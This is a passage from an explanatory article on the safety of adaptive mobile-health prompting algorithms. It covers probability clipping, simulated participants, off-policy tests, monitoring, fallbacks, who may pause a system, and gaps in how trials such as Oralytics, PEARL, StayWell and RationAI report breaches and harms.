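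Yao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that stays within these limits reaches the target power in a large enough trial, even if it picks the least helpful probabilities allowed. The proof assumes that researchers have correctly modelled ordinary behaviour and the effect, and that the amount of random variation is constant.

The researchers tested clipping in 1,000 simulated trials based on HeartSteps, each with 20 people for 90 days and a target statistical power of 80%. Only the clipped algorithms reached the target. For one algorithm, clipping reduced each person's activity by about 100 steps a day. The result was fairly robust to mistaken assumptions, but power fell when the researchers overestimated the effect of messages, and leaving out an important feature cut it to around 40% for one algorithm.

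### A minimum probability is a minimum dose

Clipping also forces the app to keep sending prompts to people who would be better off without them. The table shows how different minimums affect someone whose probability stays at the minimum throughout.

| Minimum probability | Data needed to measure the effect, compared with 0.5 | Expected prompts over 140 decision times | Expected prompts a day with 144 decision times |
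|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 70 | 72 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 28 | 28.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 times | 14 | 14.4 |
| 0.01 | 25 times | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.005 | 50 times | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The number of decision times matters as much as the minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.1, HeartSteps users who were available at all five daily decision times got at least half an activity suggestion a day on average, or 45 over 90 days. With the same minimum, an app that checks every five minutes for twelve hours would send more than 14 prompts a day on average. HeartSteps did check that often for its messages to interrupt sitting, and it used a minimum of 0.005 for them. A designer should therefore choose a minimum daily dose that everyone could tolerate and divide it by the number of decision times to get the minimum probability.

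Oralytics also set a minimum and a maximum probability of sending a prompt. It used a smooth curve that levels off at the two limits, so that small differences in the data would lead to small differences in the probabilities. Trella and colleagues explain in their paper on monitoring that the limits were meant to preserve statistical power, but they don't give the values. If the limits were 0.2 and 0.8, a participant would get between 28 and 112 prompts on average over the 140 decision times. About one in 20 participants whose probability stayed at the minimum throughout would get 36 or more by chance.

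The two purposes of clipping benefit different people. Continued learning can help the participant, whose needs may change. Statistical power mainly helps researchers and future users, so someone who clearly responds badly to prompts keeps getting them largely for other people's benefit. Participants should know this when they consent. A company that releases the app after the trial no longer needs the same power, so it can lower the minimum and explore just enough to notice changes.

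Clipping keeps the probability of sending an intervention between a set minimum and maximum, but it should apply only when a person is available. A pause button lets people mark themselves as unavailable, so that the system sends them nothing. Pausing doesn't invalidate the trial, because researchers can exclude those moments from the analysis.

### Does exploration on people need a formal guarantee?

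Researchers in control and robotics tend to expect a proof that exploration is safe. Murali and colleagues argue that when a single violation can cause damage, it isn't enough for an algorithm to be safe on average or at the end of learning. Wendl and colleagues similarly want safety to hold in every episode. On this view, an app shouldn't experiment on people without a proven limit on harm.

The teams behind HeartSteps and Oralytics chose a few mild actions, ruled out moments when a prompt could be dangerous, and let the algorithm explore within those limits. Trella and colleagues note that ethical questions come before the design of the algorithm. When an action can have side effects, as a drug can, they expect the participant's current state to restrict which actions the algorithm may choose.

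When the algorithm can choose only from a small set of vetted actions, the team can ask whether it would be acceptable for the algorithm to make the worst permitted choice every time. In Oralytics, a participant could receive at most two prompts a day for ten weeks. If dentists and participants agree that this would be no worse than annoying, the algorithm can't do anything worse, however badly it learns, as long as the software enforces the limits. The team can make this argument without a model of how people respond, a safe starting policy or a known rate at which irritation grows.

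Formal guarantees, by contrast, hold only if such assumptions are true, and even then they allow a small chance of failure. Murali and colleagues set that chance at 5% in their experiments. If an app ran a separate learner with that guarantee for each of 1,000 people, the guarantee could fail for about 50 of them.

Vetting is limited because reviewers can only judge the effects they foresee. The messages in the trial with newly qualified doctors looked harmless, yet there was some evidence that they slightly lowered mood. Reviewers may also approve each message without considering how 140 of them would affect someone who is already struggling. A method that tracked mood and sent fewer messages as it fell could, in principle, protect that person better than a fixed list of approved messages.

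The better approach depends on how much harm one action can do and whether the system can measure that harm quickly. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of software that chooses drug doses or ventilator settings, with a maximum dose at each step and a limit on the risk of death. A wrong dose can kill, and vital signs provide frequent measurements. A team building such software should want both a proven limit on exploration and a list of permitted doses.

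One extra reminder to brush or walk does little harm, and no sensor measures the burden of reminders well enough to support a proof of safety. A vetted set of messages with a strict daily maximum is more dependable than such a proof, provided the team also monitors for harm that builds up over time. This approach requires a set small enough for people to review, so it doesn't cover apps that write a new message for every occasion.

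## Testing before use, monitoring and fallback

A strict daily maximum protects people only while the software enforces it, and software can fail. During the Oralytics trial, the service that chose the prompts went down twice, it failed to read its database on three days, and a separate fault left some participants with no prompts scheduled. A team can catch some faults before anyone uses the app by testing it on simulated people and old data. To handle the rest, the team has to monitor the system while it runs and decide beforehand what people will receive when part of it breaks.

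### Building simulated people

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Oralytics team built its first simulated participants, starting with the records of 32 people who had used an earlier version of the toothbrush for 28 days.

1. They modelled how each person brushed without prompts. A single model for everybody produced people who were too alike, so they fitted three kinds of model to each person and kept the one with the smallest error.
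2. They compared the simulated brushing with the real records, including how often people skipped a session and how much their brushing times varied.
3. They added the effect of a prompt, relying on experts in oral and behavioural health because the records included no prompts. They assumed that a prompt would matter about as much as ordinary influences, such as the time of day, or less.
4. They made eight versions of the simulation. These differed in features such as whether prompts worked equally well for everyone and whether people's habits drifted during the study.

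An algorithm that does well in all eight versions is less likely to depend on one wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues recommend varying the faults as well as the people, for example by making some data arrive late or not at all.

For safety testing, the simulated people also need to be able to delete the app. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of doing so on any day, and each prompt received that day adds 0.2 percentage points. Over 70 days, about 7% of people would delete the app with no prompts, and 19% with one prompt a day. If each prompt added 1 point instead, 54% of those getting one a day would delete it. Nobody has good data for choosing between 0.2 and 1, so a team should try a range of values and find the one at which it would reject the policy. If that value is close to what experts consider plausible, the policy is too risky to release.

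The team's results should also include people who stop using the app. If the average covers only those still using it, driving away people who brush badly would raise the average.

### Counting breaches for each person

The Oralytics team judged algorithms partly by the reward of the person at the 25th percentile. That score helps reveal an algorithm that serves some people badly. But it doesn't measure harm, and it would stay the same if the people below that point did far worse.

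A simulation can also count how often a policy breaks each person's limits. Suppose an app has two decision times a day and nobody should get more than ten prompts in a week. One policy sends a prompt with probability 0.5 to everyone. Another uses 0.2 for half the people and 0.8 for the rest. The table gives the expected results over ten weeks if no counter enforces the limit.

| | Everyone at 0.5 | Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 |
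|---|---|---|
| Average prompts a day | 1 | 1 |
| Average weeks over the limit, per person | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| People over the limit in at least five weeks | Almost none | 48% |

Both policies send the same average number of prompts, but the second overloads nearly half the people for much of the trial. A counter would block the extra prompts. Running the simulation without the counter is still useful, because a policy that constantly reaches the limit will do harm if the counter fails.

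### Training on simulated runners

Simulated people can also replace real ones during the part of training when the system performs worst. In *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used simulated runners to train a program to send notifications that encourage running. They built the simulated runners from weather records and about 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch users of a fitness app.

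Each simulated runner had a memory of running that jumped to its maximum after a notification and then faded. The runner also had an urge to run, which dropped after a run and slowly recovered. Whether the runner went out depended on both, and on the weather, the day and the hour. The program decided every hour between 8:00 and 20:00 whether to send a notification, and earned a reward of 1 if the runner set off within the next hour. It could send at most 14 notifications a week.

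After 100 simulated weeks, the program still used up all its notifications early in the week. By week 1,500 it had spread them out, and by week 16,000 it sent nearly all of them when conditions were good for running. It eventually produced more runs than three schedules that sent the same number of notifications but ignored the weather. Collecting that much experience from one real person would have taken more than 300 years.

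Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of introducing the limit late. A version of the program that trained for 15,000 weeks with no limit on notifications performed dramatically worse once the limit applied. A version that trained with the limit from the start did well, even when the limit was outside the program and blocked the fifteenth notification. A team that plans to use an action filter or a counter should therefore include it in the simulation, so that the team tests the policy people will receive.

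The study doesn't show that 14 notifications a week is safe, because its simulated runners never get annoyed and a notification can only help them remember to run. The fitness app had recorded when people ran but not how they reacted to notifications, so the simulated reactions came from psychological theory. Wang and colleagues had run only a small feasibility study with real people and were planning a longer one.

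### Testing a new policy on old records

*Off-policy evaluation* relies less on guesses about people. It uses real records collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, giving more weight to actions the new policy would choose more often.

Suppose an app assigned 20,000 users at random, with equal probability, to one or two reminders a day for a week. Of the 10,000 who got one a day, 100 muted the app. Of the 10,000 who got two, 200 did. A new policy would give two a day to 80% of users. Each person's record gets the weight

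w = (probability of that action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy),

which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for people who got two reminders and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for people who got one. The estimated share of users who would mute the app under the new policy is

(200 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4) / 20,000 = 1.8%.

A *high-confidence test* adds a margin for chance. Let c be 1 for a person who muted the app and 0 for anyone else, n the number of people, w_max the largest possible weight and δ the chance of error that the team will accept. The upper bound is

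U = (average of w × c) + w_max × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The team releases the policy only if U is no higher than the limit. A policy whose true rate is above the limit passes this test with probability at most δ. With δ at 0.05, the best estimate in the example is 1.8% and the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so U is 3.2% and the policy would pass if the limit were 4%. With only 2,000 people and the same rates, the best estimate would still be 1.8%, but the margin would be 4.4 points and U would be 6.2%, so the policy would fail.

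The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any pattern of harm as long as people's results are independent. The formula also relies on accurate records of the old probabilities and on future users responding like past ones. A team that releases a new policy every week needs a stricter test, since each release is another chance of error. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over ten weeks, the team could set δ to 0.005 each time, which makes the margin a third wider.

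### Why rarely tried actions defeat the test

Suppose instead that the old policy gave two reminders a day to only 2% of the 2,000 users, or 40 people. The new policy would still give two a day to 80%, so each of those 40 people's records gets a weight of 40. If 2% of people mute the app when they get two reminders, there's a 45% chance that none of the 40 did. Every mute counted in the estimate would then come from people who got one reminder, and the estimated mute rate for the new policy would be about 0.2%, when the true rate is 1.8%.

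Many statistical tests use a normal approximation instead of Hoeffding's inequality because it needs less data. Here such a test would put the upper bound at about 0.3% and pass the policy. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 109 percentage points, so no policy could pass. Rejecting the policy is safe, but the team learns nothing about sending two reminders a day. If the old policy never tried an action, there are no records of it to weight.

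The same problem arises when a policy makes many decisions about one person. To estimate the effect of a week under the new policy, the test has to multiply the weights for all 14 decision times. If the old policy sent prompts with probability 0.5 and the new one would use 0.8, someone who got all 14 prompts would have a weight of 1.6¹⁴, or about 721, while most people's weights would be close to zero. With weights this uneven, data from 79 people, the size of the Oralytics trial, would be about as informative as data from one person.

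Clipping the probabilities also limits the weights used to evaluate other policies. With a minimum probability of 0.2, no prompt can have a weight above 5 at a single decision time. Trella and colleagues first planned to keep the Oralytics probabilities between 0.35 and 0.75, partly so that researchers could evaluate other policies afterwards.

A high-confidence test is realistic for a company with many thousands of users and a few simple options, but a clinical trial is usually too small for one. In their paper on monitoring, Trella and colleagues write that a team can validate an algorithm that learns during a trial only after the trial ends. Until then, participants depend on fixed limits and on people noticing when something goes wrong.

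### Rehearsing with the whole system

A simulation usually tests only the algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues advise teams to feed artificial data through the complete system next, then try it on a small, supervised group. They also advise keeping the development version entirely separate from the one in use, so that a half-tested change can't reach participants.

Oralytics had a pilot with 10 people, but some of its later faults depended on the number of participants. The trial had about 25 people enrolled at a time, and as more joined, the learning service began to exceed the number of requests per minute that another component would accept, so that component sent back empty replies. The blank schedules had a similar cause, because the component that fetched them timed out before it had received everyone's. A pilot of 10 people was unlikely to reveal either fault. Running the complete system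 with 100 simulated participants might have revealed both.

Testing, monitoring and fallback matter more as trials grow. The follow-on Oralytics trial has a planned enrolment of 230 adults, between January 2026 and September 2027, according to the registry entry in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

A rehearsal should also include deliberate failures. Engineers can switch off the database, delay the sensor data and stop the server, then count the prompts that reach a test phone. In the pilot of MiWaves, an app that helps young adults reduce their cannabis use, the learning algorithm and the software that delivered its prompts ran on the same machine and competed for memory until both crashed. A fallback on that machine would have crashed too, so it is safer to keep one on the phone.

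### Red, yellow and green issues

Once Oralytics was running, software checked it automatically and sorted problems by urgency.

*Red* issues, such as an unreasonable number of prompts or a failure to save records, endangered participants' experience or the scientific value of the data. When one occurred, the software immediately emailed the engineers and showed the problem on the clinical staff's dashboard.

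*Yellow* issues impaired the algorithm's ability to learn or personalise prompts, for instance because sensor data hadn't arrived. They also triggered an immediate email, but the engineers had more time to respond because a fallback kept the prompts going.

*Green* issues needed only a written record, so that researchers could allow for them when they analysed the trial.

Staff also checked daily how many prompts each participant had received, and contacted the engineers if the number was above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The automatic check raised a red alert if the algorithm had selected a prompt for a participant at all of the past 14 decision times, or at none.

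An algorithm that chooses at random will sometimes reach such thresholds by chance, so choosing a threshold requires calculating how often that would happen. The Oralytics probabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone whose probability stayed at 0.8 would get 14 prompts out of 14 in about 4% of weeks. MiWaves used a lower threshold, with an alert when someone got prompts at more than 80% of the past week's decision times. A person whose probability stayed at 0.8 would trigger it in about 45% of weeks, and staff might start to ignore such frequent alerts. But the Oralytics threshold would miss someone who got 13 prompts every week, so it is more useful for detecting broken software than for detecting when prompts have become a burden.

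Trella and colleagues report that, as of spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red issues, but participants could still miss prompts because of faults elsewhere in the system. When the other component timed out and sent blank schedules, some people got no prompts, which fits the description of a red issue. The team classed it as green because the algorithm itself had worked correctly. The automatic check counted the prompts that the algorithm chose, so it couldn't detect prompts that went missing afterwards. Staff found the problem because the dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled on their phones.

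A team that wants to protect people should therefore sort issues by what participants experience, whichever component is responsible, and count the prompts that appear on the phone. It should sort problems with saved data the same way, regardless of which component caused them. An engineering fault damaged the saved data of seven of the 79 participants. This also seems to be a red issue, though it may have started outside the algorithm or been discovered later.

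On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some people who had enrolled fraudulently, but the learning algorithm still had them on its list. Its list no longer matched the trial's, so some participants got the action meant for someone else. Counting prompts would not have revealed this fault, which the developers fixed within a day. In MiWaves the mix-up affected only whether a person got a prompt, but in an app with personal exclusions, it could send a message about weight to someone with an eating disorder. The phone can prevent this by checking that each prompt carries the right participant's identifier before showing it.

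To investigate a fault, engineers need the information that the algorithm had at the time. Ghosh and colleagues describe a HeartSteps deployment in which recent step counts often arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and nobody could then reconstruct why the algorithm had made particular choices. In Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recalculated every update from the stored data and checked that the result matched what the live system had used.

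### What went wrong in Oralytics

In their paper on the deployed algorithm, Trella and colleagues list the faults that affected the learning service between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Dates | Fault | People affected | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Couldn't read its database | 1 | Chose prompts with probability 0.5 |
| 16–17 November | Service went down | 23 each day | Used the last schedule on the phone |
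| 17 November | Couldn't read its database | 1 | Chose prompts with probability 0.5 |
| 25–30 November | Couldn't get data on app use | 1 | Left the data out of learning |
| 15–16 December | Couldn't get data on app use | 1 | Left the data out of learning |
| 24–25 January | Service went down | 24 each day | Used the last schedule on the phone |
| 21 February | Couldn't read its database | 5 | Chose prompts with probability 0.5 |

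The two outages probably affected nearly everyone enrolled at the time, but they account for only 94 of the trial's about 5,500 person-days, or less than 2%. The software detected all of these faults automatically, and a fallback planned in advance took over each time. Without the fallbacks, the team would have had to improvise changes to a registered treatment.

### The three fallbacks

Every morning, the service drew up a schedule for each participant that covered the next 70 days, and the phone downloaded it when the participant opened the app. The first fallback was for the phone to keep following the last schedule it had if no new one arrived.

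The schedule became less personal over time. For the first day, the algorithm used the person's current state. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used their latest brushing average and assumed that they hadn't opened the app. After that, it chose each prompt with probability 0.5.

This worked well for a two-day outage, but it also happened when someone stopped opening the app, even if nothing had failed. After two weeks, that person would get an average of one prompt a day from a schedule that no longer depended on how they were brushing. Some had probably forgotten the app, while others may have been avoiding it because the prompts annoyed them.

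A stored schedule also needs an end date. Gullapalli and colleagues excluded ten participants from their analysis because problems synchronising phones with the study's servers caused messages outside the 70-day study period. They don't explain exactly how this happened, but a 70-day schedule downloaded on day 40 would run until day 109 unless something cut it short. The phone could have prevented late messages by storing each person's last day in the study and showing no messages after it.

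The second fallback took over when the service couldn't build a schedule from the person's data, and chose each action with probability 0.5. Under the third, if a record was missing or malformed, the service stored what it had but didn't use it to update the policy, so bad data from one person couldn't change everyone's prompts.

Sending each prompt with probability 0.5 is simple and gives researchers useful data, but it ignores the person's state, the penalty for a high dose, and anything the algorithm has learned about who responds badly. If the algorithm had lowered someone's probability to 0.2, the fallback would raise their average from 0.4 prompts a day to 1. In Oralytics the fallback did little harm, because nobody could get more than two prompts a day and the faults were short.

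The same fallback could be dangerous in another app. With the 144 daily decision times that HeartSteps used for its messages about sitting, it would send an average of 72 prompts a day. A fallback therefore needs its own safety check, which should run on the phone and work without the server:

- It applies the same rules on driving, pauses and excluded messages as the main system.
- It counts the prompts that have already appeared and enforces the daily maximum.
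- It never uses a higher probability than the last one the algorithm computed for that person, a copy of which the phone can store.

The follow-on Oralytics trial mostly avoids the problem, because its system learns only when to send prompts. If the learning fails, prompts may arrive at bad times, but the average number sent doesn't change.

### Who may pause the system

A fallback handles faults that the team foresaw. For anything else, somebody must be able to stop the prompts, and the protocol should name that person before the trial begins. Otherwise a worried staff member may spend a day finding out whose decision it is. A mistaken pause usually means a few missed reminders, so it makes sense to let any staff member pause the system but only one or two senior people restart it. At least one of those senior people should be a clinician who didn't build the algorithm.

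| Evidence | Who pauses | What stops | What people receive meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant has had enough | The participant, in the app | That person's prompts | Nothing, until they resume |
| Someone gets more than the daily maximum | The software, automatically | That person's prompts | Nothing, until engineers find the cause |
| A prompt appears while someone is driving, or one person gets another's message | Any member of staff | Prompts for everyone | Nothing, until engineers fix and test the check |
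| Three of 25 participants mute the app in one week | Any member of staff | Learning and personalised prompts | A fixed schedule with fewer prompts |
| A participant reports thoughts of self-harm | Any member of staff | That person's prompts | A call from a clinician |

These rules are examples, and a team should work out how often its own would cause a false alarm. If 2% of participants normally mute the app each week, three or more out of 25 would do so by chance in about 1.3% of weeks. Over a 30-week trial, there's roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one unnecessary pause, which is tolerable. If a bad update raised the rate to 10%, the rule would have a 46% chance of triggering in the first week and a 71% chance within two. Waiting for stronger evidence would prevent some false alarms, but more people would mute the app in the meantime.

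A pause also has to reach the phones. In a system like Oralytics, each phone follows a stored schedule, which keeps prompts going during an outage but would also keep them going if the server were stopped in an emergency. Opening the app would normally load a new schedule, but the people most annoyed by the prompts are the least likely to open it.

Stored schedules could expire after a week. Both Oralytics outages lasted two days, so a one-week schedule would have lasted through either one for anyone who had opened the app in the five days before it began. The server can also instruct phones to cancel their scheduled prompts, but a phone without a connection wouldn't receive the instruction, so the expiry date is still necessary.

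During a pause, an app should by default send no walking suggestions or brushing reminders. An app that reminds people to take medicine should instead switch to plain reminders at fixed times, which the phone can deliver without the server or the algorithm. In either case, someone must review the pause by a set date. Otherwise, participants could go without support for weeks, as they did when a server fault blocked the HeartSteps messages about sitting.

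## Judging from trial results whether people were protected

Anyone thinking of using a system that has been through a trial has to rely mainly on the published results, which researchers usually write to show whether the prompts worked. To judge whether the prompts did harm, a reader has to check who left the trial, who is missing from the analysis and what the researchers didn't measure.

### What happened in PEARL

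PEARL, the trial of activity prompts for Fitbit users, is one of the largest tests of a learning system of this kind. Lee and colleagues enrolled people between February and June 2024, and their results paper is dated November 2026. They randomly assigned 13,463 people to four arms for 60 days. One arm got no prompts. The other three got one prompt a day from the same vetted library, with 12 possible combinations of theme and delivery time. In one of these three arms, the software chose among the 12 at random. In another, it followed a fixed rule based on what people had said kept them from exercising. In the third, it used a bandit algorithm.

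| Arm | People assigned | People analysed | Extra steps a day in month two, compared with no nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 3,304 | 1,813 (55%) | – |
| Random | 3,337 | 1,902 (57%) | 63 |
| Fixed rule | 3,419 | 2,003 (59%) | 75 |
| Learning | 3,403 | 1,993 (59%) | 210 |

The learning algorithm could change the topic and timing of nudges, but it always sent one a day. Poor learning therefore couldn't increase the number anyone received. All 12 of its options included a nudge, so people who had had enough kept getting one a day until they turned notifications off or left the study. The Fitbit app's usual reminders to be active also continued in every arm, which brought the total above one a day, but the paper doesn't report that total.

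The learning arm's gain of 210 steps over no nudges is about two minutes of walking, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46 to 374 steps. The learning arm did not differ significantly from the random arm (147 steps, adjusted P = 0.19) or the fixed-rule arm (135 steps, adjusted P = 0.20). The abstract presents the 210 steps as a primary result, but the methods section lists four other comparisons as primary, and none of them was significant. Because the benefit is small and uncertain, it can justify only a small burden.

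### Two mistakes that matter for safety

Lee and colleagues report that the step analysis included 7,711 people, or 68.0% of those enrolled. The correct percentage is 57.3%. A reader who relied on the printed percentage would think about 4,300 people were missing from the results, but 5,752 were.

The other problem is that the paper describes exploration inconsistently. It defines ε as the probability that the system ignores the model's recommendation and picks one of the 12 options at random, and gives ε as 0.7 or 0.8. By that definition, 42 to 48 of a person's 60 nudges were random. But the paper also says that a lower ε means more exploration, which is true only if ε is the probability of following the model. In that case, 12 to 18 nudges were random.

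In another trial, this ambiguity could hide how much of what people received was experimental. It matters less in PEARL because the trial tested the extreme case, a random arm in which people received only random nudges for 60 days. On average, they walked about as much as people who received no nudges.

### Withdrawal is a crude sign of burden

1,522 people (11.3%) formally withdrew from PEARL. The rate was highest in the arm that got no nudges, at 13.5%, and averaged 10.6% across the other three. With groups this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who heard nothing from the study may have been more inclined to leave.

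The lower withdrawal rate in the nudged arms therefore doesn't show that nudges bothered nobody. They could have annoyed 3% of people into leaving while keeping another 6% who would otherwise have left out of disappointment. Withdrawals would then fall by three percentage points, and the overall rate wouldn't reveal the 3% who left annoyed. Separating the two effects requires asking people why they left.

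Many annoyed people never formally withdraw. PEARL participants could turn notifications off in the app's settings, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

Payment also affects who stays. PEARL did not pay its participants. According to *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention on Improving Patient-Provider Health Care*, people in DIAMANTE, a trial of texts about physical activity, got $110 for completing the study. Two of its three arms received two extra texts a day for six months. The payment gave people who tired of those texts a reason to stay, so low dropout in DIAMANTE would be weaker evidence than in PEARL that the burden was acceptable.

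The response rate in StayWell, the 60-day texting programme for mood, is a more sensitive measure. Everyone received the same daily question about their mood, and two of the three arms also received tips. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports that people without tips answered 81% of the questions, compared with 76% of those who got random tips and 74% of those who got tips chosen by an algorithm. The extra messages seem to have made people less willing to respond, although they stayed in the study. Other trials could make the same comparison without asking participants any extra questions.

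### Ratings come from people who are still paying attention

PEARL participants could give each nudge a thumbs up or down, and 5,514 of them rated 92,945 nudges. The three nudged arms could have received up to about 610,000 nudges, so roughly 15% were rated. People liked 90% of the rated nudges about ability but only 79% of those about physical opportunity, meaning chances to be active in their surroundings. (The paper's counts for each theme add up to far more than the total number of ratings, so only the percentages are usable.) Comments suggested that some physical opportunity nudges relied on sidewalks or stairs that people didn't have nearby. This feedback is useful for safety because the team can fix those messages.

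General approval is harder to interpret. In the exit survey, 78% of respondents in the learning arm said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family starting to get fit, but so did 49% of respondents in the arm that received no nudges. This suggests that some of the approval was goodwill towards the study. Only 617 of the 3,403 people assigned to the learning arm answered the question.

### What missing people could hide

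Besides the 1,522 people who withdrew, Lee and colleagues excluded 1,511 who recorded too few days of steps. Most of the others missing from the analysis seem to have failed a check of the entry criteria, which is less worrying. The team found that the data were not missing purely by chance and ran a further analysis that filled the gaps with statistical estimates. These estimates can't account for things nobody recorded, such as a person taking off the tracker because the nudges made them feel bad.

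If every arm lost the same share of people, nudges would have had to reduce walking by an average of about 530 steps a day among the 3,033 people not analysed to cancel the average gain of 210 among those who were. That seems unlikely, but the results would not show serious harm to thirty of the people left out.

The risk is greater when the analysis includes only people who kept using the app. In *Reducing alcohol consumption in UK armed forces veterans*, Leightley, Williamson and colleagues (2026) tested RationAI, which chose notifications to help veterans drink less. They allocated 2,120 people to personalised or generic notifications but analysed only the 728 who used the app for at least six of the 12 weeks.

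The paper's exclusion figures also need checking. As printed, 833 of the 902 people in the personalised group used the app too little to be included, or 92%, compared with 46% in the generic group. This looks like a disaster for personalised notifications. But 902 − 833 is 69, and the paper analyses 343 people in that group. Swapping the two exclusion figures makes both groups add up:

902 − 559 = 343 and 1,218 − 833 = 385.

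The corrected losses are 62% in the personalised group and 68% in the generic group. The personalised group, which got about three times as many notifications, was therefore slightly more likely to keep using the app. However, the team allocated people in order of sign-up, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

StayWell's analysis leaves out people who matter for safety too. It excludes 54 people who texted "STOP", after 17 days on average. The paper gives this as 3%, but 54 is 4.2% of the 1,272 people enrolled. The analysis also excludes 97 people in the algorithm's arm who, because of a coding error, didn't get messages as intended. The paper doesn't report how many "STOP" texts came from each arm or what those 97 people received.

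### How an average benefit can include harm

An average gain of 210 steps could mean that everyone gained 210, or that 80% of people gained 300 and 20% lost 150. The second pattern would barely affect the spread of step counts. In PEARL, the standard deviation in month two was about 2,100 steps, and the second pattern would raise it by only about 8.

A better check is to compare the share of people in each arm who got much worse. Suppose daily steps fell by at least 1,000 for 12% of people without nudges and 15% of people with them. Then the nudges must have caused a drop that large in at least 3% of people. Lee and colleagues don't report such a figure, and they call for further analysis of how the effect varied between people.

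In StayWell, depression scores fell by an average of 2.8 points, or 25%, with no significant difference between arms. The standard deviation of the change was about 4.9 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of people finished with a worse score than they started with. Much of this would be ordinary fluctuation. Comparing the share who got worse in each arm would show whether the messages contributed, but the paper gives only averages, including in an exploratory analysis that found the algorithm helped people with milder symptoms more than random messages did.

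Step counts also can't reveal a drop in mood, like the slight one in the trial with newly qualified doctors.

### When nobody reports a serious event

Suppose that none of the 79 people in Oralytics had a serious adverse event. If each person's true risk were p, the chance of seeing no events among n people would be

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the *rule of three*: the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/n. For 79 people, the bound is 3.8%. At that rate, an app with a million users would harm 38,000 of them, yet about one in 20 trials the size of Oralytics would find no cases.

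The right sample for judging whether people were protected is everyone who received prompts, because people whose brushing data were lost could still have been harmed. Trella and colleagues could use data from only 72 Oralytics participants, and Gullapalli and colleagues used 69.

The bound also assumes that staff would have noticed every event. If they noticed only half, it would double to 7.6%. It applies only to people like those in the trial, over a similar period. If eight of the 79 had a history of depression and none came to harm, the risk for people with that history could still be as high as 31%. (For groups this small, the exact formula is better than 3/n, which would give 38%.)

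A trial as large as PEARL could rule out much lower rates of serious events. If nobody in its three nudged arms had one, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/10,159, or 0.03%. But the paper gives no adverse-event figures, so a reader can't tell whether there were no events or nobody looked for them.

### Prompts, breaches and harms in other trials

The table compares three recent trials by what their main papers report.

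| Trial | Messages per person | Breaches of limits | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL (2026) | Only the planned number, one a day | Not reported | Not reported |
| RationAI (2026) | Average of 47.7 personalised or 16.3 generic over 12 weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| StayWell (2025) | Average number of tips in each category | Not reported, apart from the coding error | 20 safety alerts, one of them genuine |

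Two of the three report how many messages people received, one reports harms, and none reports how often the system broke a limit on messages.

The RationAI averages are useful, but the paper doesn't give a maximum, and an average of 47.7 with a standard deviation of 18.8 implies that some people got far more. Leightley and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of personalised content from that of extra notifications. PEARL avoids this problem because all three nudged arms had the same dose.

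In StayWell, the algorithm could choose to send no tip, but it did so on an average of only 8.2 days per person, compared with 8.4 days when the choice was random. Having that option therefore did not reduce the average burden. The algorithm was designed to raise mood ratings, and its published description includes no separate incentive to send fewer messages.

Keywords in people's replies triggered StayWell's safety alerts. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false alarms, some set off by "skills", which contains "kill", and "San Diego", which contains "die". The genuine alert came from a participant who replied to a tip about improving their mood by saying that they could just die. The lead researcher checked that the person was safe and sent crisis-line details. Reporting these alerts is good practice, but a keyword list can miss people, so one genuine alert doesn't mean that only one person was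 in danger.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent account of breaches. In Oralytics and in MiWaves, the cannabis app, the teams checked whether the algorithm had assigned an unreasonable number of prompts or used a probability outside its permitted range, and they never detected either. Reporting this is more informative than not mentioning breaches at all, but it covers only the limits they checked, and one MiWaves participant still got the option meant for somebody else.

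The rule of three is valid only for independent events, but one software fault can affect everybody on the same day. The rule therefore can't be used to conclude that fewer than 0.03% of the 11,060 decisions in Oralytics could have broken a limit.

Older trials have similar gaps. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health programme that sent 1.12 million nudges in 12 weeks. People opened 13.1% of them, and rated 11.7% of those useful and 1.9% not useful. The paper concludes that participants received the nudges very well, but the ratings cover less than 2% of the nudges sent. In *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (2021), Wang, Sporrel and colleagues put the policy trained on simulated runners into an app for real people, with the same weekly limit. They enrolled 11 people, sent reminders for one week and analysed data from seven. Even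 if none of the seven came to harm, the true risk of harm could be as high as 35%.

The problem extends beyond systems that learn. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, the review of 61 interventions for young people, aimed to compare user engagement and ethical issues but couldn't, because the studies reported both too sparsely and inconsistently.

### Figures a trial report should contain

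Most of these figures come from records that a well-run trial already keeps. The report should give them separately for each arm:

- how many people received prompts, how many the team analysed and why the others are missing;
- the average and highest number of prompts per person, counted on the phone and including every source;
- the number of times the system broke each limit and how many people this affected, even if the answer is zero;
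- the share of prompts that the system chose at random to learn from;
- how many people withdrew, muted the prompts or deleted the app, when they did so and, where known, why;
- the share of people who got substantially worse, both on the main outcome and on mood;
- the number of adverse events and how staff looked for them, with an upper bound on the risk if they found none.
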